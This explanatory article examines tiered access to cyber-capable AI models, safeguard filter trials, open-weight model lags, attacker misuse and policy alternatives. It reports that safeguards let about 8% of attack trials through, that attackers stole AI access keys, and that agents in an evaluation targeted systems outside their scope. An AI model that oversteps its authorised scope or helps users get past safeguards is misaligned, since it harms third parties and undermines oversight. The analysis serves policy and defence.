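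Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that running such infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify anyone for Specialized Access, the top tier. A power-grid operator's staff, for example, can use Defense Access to investigate intrusions and find out whether a reported flaw affects their control systems. If the operator has a team that stages break-ins, it can apply for Red Team Access and cite its listing in the sector's official register as part of the evidence.

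Specialized Access is for teams that are authorized to attack such systems and can show which necessary work Red Team Access blocks. Anthropic vets each applicant with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). This tier still forbids physical damage, so a test that might wreck a transformer would presumably have to use a simulator.

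An operator that lacks specialists may get more from the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic launched in October. The program sends engineers as well as AI models to people who protect the equipment behind power grids, water systems and transport networks.

### A test of the tiers

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, an evaluation of multi-stage cyberattacks. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the safeguards stopped the general model at the first prompt every time. They blocked 46 of 50 trials with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of 50 trials, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

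The Red Team result was expected, because that tier exists to permit authorised attacks. Todd notes that some actions remain blocked in real time, such as deploying ransomware. But the filters did not restrict approved users in the kinds of attack tested, so protection against a dishonest approved user depends on the checks before approval and the monitoring after it.

With Defense Access, four of the 50 trials (8%) got past the filters. The model failed in about a third of trials even without safeguards, so at its usual success rate, roughly three of those four attacks would have succeeded. Fifty trials are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share that gets past the filters could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

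A determined user can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 57%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks a request once will probably block it again. One practical reason to keep usage records is that ten blocked attacks in a row would stand out in them.

The test covers only attacks, so a filter that blocked every request would have scored perfectly. The general model's result doesn't show how often its safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce false alarms in secure coding.

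### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also had three levels in May 2026, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration tests and similar work.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The default model refused to write an exploit for it. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote one and built a vulnerable test server to run it against. It would not attack a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber would.

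OpenAI's middle level therefore allowed a working exploit for a known flaw. Anthropic lists exploit development only under Red Team Access, so the two companies seem to set different limits. Individuals could also join OpenAI's scheme, so in May a maintainer like Priya might have got help from OpenAI that Anthropic's current rules would not allow. At this level, OpenAI still blocked attacks on other people's systems, password theft, and techniques for staying hidden after a break-in.

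In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale for cyber capabilities. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power.

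GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI is initially offering it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. An organisation needs Daybreak Red, the programme's highest level, and then a further approval for this model, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. It must also use multi-factor authentication and single sign-on, in which one company login controls each employee's access. The preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber closes on 1 February 2027.

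In May, approval gave users access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and didn't expect to outperform GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the new model as a major advance in finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so software owners without approval may now lack a more capable tool as well as a more permissive one.

### Results without the model

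A software owner who wants a list of flaws doesn't necessarily need to control the model that finds them. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. The risk is much lower if the user can receive only a specific result, such as a patch.

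Since August, customers on Claude Enterprise plans have been able to use Mythos 5 to run scans in Claude Security, the company's code scanner. The user chooses a repository (a store of a project's code), and the scanner returns each suspected flaw with its type, its severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. The user can't tell Mythos 5 to turn a finding into an exploit. Anyone who wants to work on a fix interactively uses whichever models the customer already has, and a person must approve every patch.

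Anthropic is also working with security companies that build Mythos into their products. A hospital could then buy a repair tool that uses the model without joining the Cyber Verification Program itself. OpenAI's Codex Security offers a similar service and tests suspected flaws in isolated environments before proposing patches. Selected maintainers of critical open-source projects can get conditional access to Codex Security.

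Restricting the output lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because findings and fixes also help attackers. Someone who scanned another company's stolen code could give the results to a less restricted model and ask it to write an exploit.

Google has used a more closed arrangement for its Big Sleep agent, which The Next Web describes as similar in purpose to Codex Security. In 2024 and 2025, Google's own researchers ran Big Sleep on open-source programs, including the SQLite database, and reported flaws to the developers. The developers did not have to apply for access to get the results, but Google chose which programs to scan.

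#### OSS Scanner

Through OSS Scanner, Anthropic sends reports from its strongest models to open-source maintainers who sign up. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, each report explains a suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it. Nobody at Anthropic reviews the findings first, because human review had become a bottleneck.

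Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave the scheme at any time. Unreviewed findings have no fixed publication deadline. If Anthropic later confirms one through its usual disclosure process, a 90-day period may begin when it notifies the maintainers.

Professional testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, across 48 projects. They judged 85 suitable for disclosure, 11 genuine but already known or duplicated, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the OpenSSL encryption library, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them at once.

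These results are compatible with the curl maintainers rejecting more than half of their published reports, because the testers mostly judged whether a flaw was real, not whether it mattered to the project. The testers also saw only findings that the scanner had rated high or critical.

Priya's photo library might not qualify for Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, which is for established projects that are critical to infrastructure and users' security. Anthropic considers how many other projects depend on a candidate and whether it handles input from strangers. Hers does handle such input, which would help her application. But Anthropic designed the service for teams that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws, and a volunteer with three hours a week may not be keeping up.

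### How could a provider confirm who owns the code?

Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for scanning "code you own", but ownership is hard to prove and often isn't the most useful thing to check. An open-source licence lets anyone read, copy and test a program, so who receives the findings matters more than who owns the code. For a live system, the tool's provider needs to know who may authorise an attack on it.

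Anthropic requires in-house teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This makes the team's company responsible if it lies, but doesn't show that the permission is real. In May, OpenAI wrote that broader access would require stronger confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

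Providers could ask for stronger technical evidence. The table gives several possibilities.

| Evidence | What it would show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a repository | The user can reach that copy of the code | Anyone can upload public or stolen code to a repository of their own |
| A code word added to the project's official repository | The user can change the official version | The account may be stolen, or its holder dishonest |
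| A code word signed with the key that the maker uses for its releases | The user controls the maker's signing key | Customers and bounty hunters with a good reason to test the program don't have the key |
| A code word placed on a live website | The user controls that website | Other companies may own the systems behind it |
| Written permission from the owner | An outside tester has been authorised, if the document is genuine | The provider has to check who signed it |

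Companies that issue website security certificates already use the code-word method to confirm that an applicant controls a site. An AI company could do the same for each live target and let its agent connect only to targets that pass. The café chain would pass for its own website but fail for the payment company's server, which it has no right to attack. For the franchisees' tills, it would need written permission.

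Anthropic already uses a related check for customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. These customers run a command to prove that they administer the cloud account they want to link, but they could still direct Claude at someone else's software.

Proof of control is especially important for OSS Scanner because an impostor who enrolled Priya's library would receive descriptions of its unfixed flaws and instructions for reproducing them. Anthropic asks core maintainers to enrol through a pull request, a proposed change to the scanner's own GitHub repository. Other people can see the request, and Anthropic could compare the account that made it with the accounts that approve changes to the library.

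Even a genuine maintainer may be dishonest. In 2024, a software engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. One of the project's maintainers had planted it after about two years of apparently helpful work, and would have passed any test of whether they controlled the official code.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, which should help prevent agents from targeting outsiders, as agents did in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation. But the user sets that scope, and the training doesn't check whether the user is authorised to test the systems in it. If a thief falsely claims to own a server, an agent that stays perfectly within scope will still attack it.

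Private test copies are the hardest case. A thief can install the café's till software on a laptop and search it for flaws without connecting to anyone else's system. The provider sees much the same activity as in a self-audit, and there is no live website to put a code word on. The provider could require a signature from the software's maker, but that would also shut out bounty hunters and customers who test the programs they rely on. Otherwise, it has to depend on knowing who the user is and noticing if an exploit from that account later turns up in a real attack.

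## Do limits on access favour defenders?

Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their strongest security models for approved users because they expect this to hinder attackers more than defenders. Their case depends on four premises. The restricted models have to be stronger than anything attackers can use. Software owners have to use that lead to repair their code. The approval checks have to let owners in and keep attackers out. Owners without access also have to end up safer, since no scheme admits everyone.

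### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

An attacker who can't get Anthropic's Mythos can download an open-weight model and run it where no company is watching. Limiting access therefore helps defenders only to the extent that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag in days. For each major open-weight release, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index of general ability. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December.

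Two other groups measured the lag on security work specifically: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the research organisation Epoch AI in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
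| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best US model | 175 days at release |
| 70 short security tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attack on a simulated company network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Index of security ability (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The lag on security work seems to be longer than the general lag, though the tests cover different models. It is also shrinking from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, so approved users of Mythos may have a longer lead than his figures suggest.

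AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Chinese company Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, soon came close. It announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are both good at building complete exploits on their own. Barry's estimate, counted back from August, is lower and puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The two assessments are compatible if GLM-5.3 can build such exploits but succeeds less often than Mythos Preview.

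A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability, because exploitation scores are rising fast. British and American government testers tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, on exploiting 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% and that Kimi K3 fell far short. An owner can tell from the lag how long there is to make repairs, and from the difference in scores how much protection the limit gives in the meantime.

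### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking data?

Moonshot tried to release a strong model with less hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
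|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, whose weights came out about three months earlier. If success on one flaw doesn't affect success on another, an attacker with two suitable flaws would exploit at least one 96% of the time, compared with 99% without the cuts. Attackers can also download DeepSeek's model if they find the released one too weak.

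The cuts affect defenders as well. A programmer who uses Kimi K3.1 Pro to prove that the café's app has flaws will fail twice as often. Moonshot's approach may still be useful, because it keeps one company from making freely available models more capable. It would do more if every maker of open-weight models made similar cuts.

### Have attackers used AI to build exploits?

In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a web-based administration tool (Hackread, *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*). The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that its early discovery may have stopped them. Google thought it unlikely that the criminals had used Mythos. In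 the same research, Google found state-sponsored groups from China, North Korea and Russia using AI to look for vulnerabilities (The Next Web, *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*).

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) described a campaign run largely by AI agents. By autumn 2026, every class of attacker Anthropic investigated had adopted the same way of working, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one operation, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage found flaws in camera-streaming services and used them to watch victims' live video. In another, criminals exploited a flaw in a business software provider and took data from thousands of its customers' organisations.

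*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* adds two cases from 2026. In one, a language model carried out an entire ransomware operation. In the other, attackers used a freely available agent program to break into Thailand's finance ministry.

This establishes that criminals and states use AI to attack software, but it is weaker evidence that they need the strongest models. All the attackers in Anthropic's report used its ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and much of their success came from simpler methods than new exploits. One criminal, for example, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Anthropic considers exploit development a smaller danger than the speed that AI adds to every other stage of an attack.

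Anthropic found no cases of hacking that used its Fable or Mythos models. This supports the case for limits on access, but the company is judging its own scheme and can report only the misuse it detects.

Restricted models may matter most for new flaws. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that an open-weight model is enough to exploit flaws that a project has already fixed in public. Lee's team at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. In the attack that Lambert (2026) quotes from this work in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, a Firefox user only had to visit a web page for an attacker to copy files from their computer. Shipping the fixes sooner would have prevented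 this, but limiting access to Mythos would not have.

### Has the lead gone into repairs?

Fasano and colleagues defend the limits on access to Mythos Preview by pointing out that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. This head start clearly helped owners with enough staff, such as Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in a single release of Firefox.

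Elsewhere, vulnerabilities have been found faster than they could be fixed. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports a statement by Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, that banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix". Chainguard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells secured versions of open-source software, but maintainers describe it too. Messages to the OpenSSL team's security inbox rose from about nine a month to roughly 70.

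The number of flaws owners can repair during the lead is its length times the pace of repair. Maintainers have been fixing about three a day of the flaws that Anthropic reports to them. At that pace, a lead of four to seven months allows about 370 to 640 repairs, a small part of the backlog. Doubling the pace would add as many repairs during the lead as doubling its length, and the faster pace would keep helping after open-weight models caught up.

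In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that the kernel's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed duplicate reports from researchers using the same AI tools, according to Poireault. The duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they also suggest that attackers with similar tools would find many of these flaws, which makes each repair more valuable.

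### Whom do the checks stop?

Checks on access can mistakenly turn away defenders or admit attackers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, the model passed some security requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that some legitimate security work might be diverted as a result. Defenders whose requests are diverted still get an answer, but the weaker model may miss the flaw.

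No company has published how many honest applicants it rejects, so we don't know how much harm this does, but a hypothetical example shows that it could be large. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are criminals. The checks catch nine of the ten, but also wrongly reject 5% of the honest applicants, or about 500 defenders. The checks are still worthwhile if each criminal they stop would have done more than about 55 times as much harm as a defender suffers by being rejected. That is plausible for someone who would attack hospitals, but much less so for a petty thief.

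As open-weight models improve, limits on access do less to hinder criminals and less harm to the defenders who are refused, because the free alternative is closer in quality to the restricted model.

Attackers can also avoid the checks by stealing an account that has already passed them. According to Anthropic's September report, criminals stole AI access keys from companies they broke into and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had belonged to a member of Anthropic's Defense Access tier, whose members must replace their keys every week, it would have stopped working at least two weeks sooner.

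A record of honest work doesn't rule out crime either. One of the extortionists claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he was extorting. Published credits and bounty payments show that an applicant can find flaws, but not whether the applicant also uses them for crime.

Monitoring can catch some of what the checks miss. By studying how the Russian group used Claude, Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, and it shares such intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. But monitoring often works too late to protect the first victim. One of the criminals' break-ins went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, so banning the account after a day would have protected only the next target.

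AISI points out that once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor every user, ban anyone or withdraw the model. Stricter limits on closed models therefore involve a trade-off, because they may push attackers towards open-weight models, where nobody can watch them. No safeguard is reliable enough to make up for this, because people find ways around safeguards on both kinds of model.

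### What about owners outside the scheme?

Limits can protect owners who have no access themselves. If a member of Glasswing finds a flaw in an encryption library and the maintainers repair it, every program that uses the library becomes safer once updated. The café chain's app benefits this way through the dozens of libraries it contains. But nobody in the scheme has a reason to look at the chain's own refund code, whereas an attacker with an open-weight model might.

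By June, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments, after organisations had spent two months lobbying for it, according to Axios. A large bank can afford to lobby, but a volunteer like Priya, the photo library's maintainer, can't. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company wanted open-source developers and smaller security teams to have advanced defensive tools, rather than have a few closed-model companies control those tools. Z.ai was also promoting its own product, but its motives don't affect whether its point about small teams is right.

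Anthropic replies that owners without direct access can still get findings through Claude Security and OSS Scanner. This answers much of the complaint about small companies, but it is less convincing for small open-source projects like Priya's, which OSS Scanner may not accept.

#### Foreign owners and the US government

Owners outside the United States face a further obstacle. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, Mythos was subject to US export controls, while anyone in the world could download the Chinese model, according to Cyber Security News' *China's New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection*. A hospital in Brazil might then have found it easier to get a capable security model from China than from the United States. The US government also helps Anthropic vet applicants for its top tier, so a foreign power company might hesitate to describe its weak points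 in an application.

US government reviews concentrate on closed models. Forkast reports that Executive Order 14409 set a deadline of 1 August for a White House framework. The voluntary framework covers cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but not, so far, open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The government does test some open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. A US ban could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

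#### The power to choose

Axios argued in June that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. It also pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals. Because the same policy can be both prudent and profitable, it is hard for outsiders to tell why an AI company has refused a particular applicant.

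An approved security firm can find flaws that its rivals can't, and may win their customers. If it depends on that access, it also has a reason not to criticise the AI company that granted it. Publishing the criteria for each tier of access, as Anthropic does, reduces this problem, and an independent appeal against a refusal would reduce it further. Competition would also help, since a firm that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI or use an open-weight model.

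Anthropic and OpenAI can reply that someone has to decide who gets access, and that only they can see how people use their models. They also have a commercial interest in warning people about free alternatives. Anthropic's criticism of GLM-5.3, for example, concerns a competitor's product, although Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

### The Wassenaar precedent

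Governments have tried to restrict attack tools before, and unintentionally restricted defenders too. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on controlling exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013, its members added "intrusion software" to its list of controlled items to keep attack tools from spreading across borders.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* recounts critics' objections that the controls hindered routine security research, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug bounties. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds the café's voucher flaw and wants to send a working proof to a programmer in Chicago. Under a broad reading of the rule, the researcher might first need an export licence, which a criminal would not bother to get.

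Between 2015 and 2017, researchers, bounty platforms and large software companies protested against the controls. The United States declined to implement them as originally written, and the members later narrowed them to allow harmless security work. The problem was that a proof of concept and an attacker's exploit can be the same code, so a rule that describes the code will cover both. Trusted access tries to avoid this by judging the user instead of the code.

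An AI company can correct a bad trusted-access rule within days, whereas the Wassenaar members took years to correct their export controls. But researchers could challenge those controls in public and persuade governments to change them, while a defender whom an AI company rejects has no similar way to challenge the decision.

### What else could help defenders?

#### Open release

Supporters of open release want defenders everywhere to have the tools, and accept that attackers will have them too. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. He told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, called this overstated. He said a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

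Open-weight models have practical advantages for a self-audit. An owner can run one privately, which keeps the findings in-house, and no provider can change or withdraw the model partway through. They can also be far cheaper, though attackers benefit equally from the lower price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

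The release of GLM-5.3 was a partial test of how dangerous open models are. In early October, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. By contrast, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

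A run of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software then followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He expected an expensive period of adjustment rather than a collapse.

A disclosure shows that a defender has learned about a flaw, not that an attacker has used it, so the disclosures don't settle the question. Open weights also weren't their only cause, since Wiz found that month's PHP flaw with the help of closed models from Google and OpenAI. Counts of actual attacks would be better evidence, but VulnCheck's figures stop in June and Google's in August, too early to show what attackers have done with GLM-5.3. If those counts stay level through the winter, Lambert's original view will look much stronger. If they rise, openness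 will be one of several possible causes, but a release of open weights can't be reversed, while an access scheme can.

#### Staged release

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights to give defenders a short head start. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. It contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting registration schemes of OpenAI and Anthropic.

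Two weeks is long enough to test a model but too short for most repairs. PHP took 58 days to release a fix after receiving Wiz's report. Even if the café chain had a patch ready on the first day, and half of the unpatched cafés installed it each week, 100 of its 400 cafés would still be vulnerable when the developer released the weights. A delay of two or three months would let owners make many more repairs, but the developer would lose customers if a rival published a similar model in the meantime.

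#### Priority access for defenders

*Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, argues for "differential access", which means giving defenders better or earlier access than everyone else. Limits on access are mainly meant to keep attackers out, while differential access also involves deciding which defenders should go first and what help they need to use the tools.

BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* credits the Glasswing project with buying time by giving strong tools to trusted users, but points out that securing critical infrastructure may take years, while AI advances in months. It considers the most likely outcome to be a temporary advantage for well-resourced defenders.

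That outcome depends partly on who gets access first. A provider that starts with its largest customers protects organisations that already have security teams. It could instead start with the maintainers of widely used libraries, because one repair there protects thousands of other programs. Priya has three hours a week for her project, so besides access she would need someone to check the findings and write the patches.

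#### Larger bounties

Gervais and Zhou's comparison of thieves and bounty hunters suggests raising bounties, so that hunters earn a larger share of what a thief could steal using the same flaw. This needs no identity checks and works in any country. But higher bounties also attract more reports, and many projects can't handle the ones they already get. Poireault notes that the curl project ended its paid bounty in January 2026 because it was getting too many poor AI-written reports.

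The payoff model also wrongly treats reporting a flaw and exploiting it as alternatives. The extortionist who claimed bounties from his own victims did both. Someone who does this collects twice, and a larger bounty only increases the total. Bounties work best when the owner can repair the flaw quickly and check whether anyone has already used it.

#### Paid help with repairs

Several organisations have concluded that maintainers need money and staff more than they need further findings. Poireault describes five industry projects that started between May and July 2026. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, Chainguard launched Athena, and the Linux Foundation launched Akrites. A group of financial companies and an alliance led by Nvidia followed. In July, the White House also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to receive vulnerability reports and speed up fixes.

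This approach gives attackers much less than a new exploit generator would, though they can still study the patches. It also remains useful however quickly open-weight models improve. The main uncertainty is who benefits. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell exists to serve the company's business customers. Its repairs will help Priya's other users only if Red Hat passes them back to the original projects. Gold Eagle covers open-source software, which people use everywhere, but otherwise focuses on American critical infrastructure.

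Money for writing fixes won't be enough by itself. In GitHub's pilot, maintainers fixed more than half of the reported flaws, but only about a quarter of those fixes had reached an official release by mid-November. Funders would also have to pay for testing and releasing the fixes, and for helping organisations such as hospitals install them without interrupting their work.
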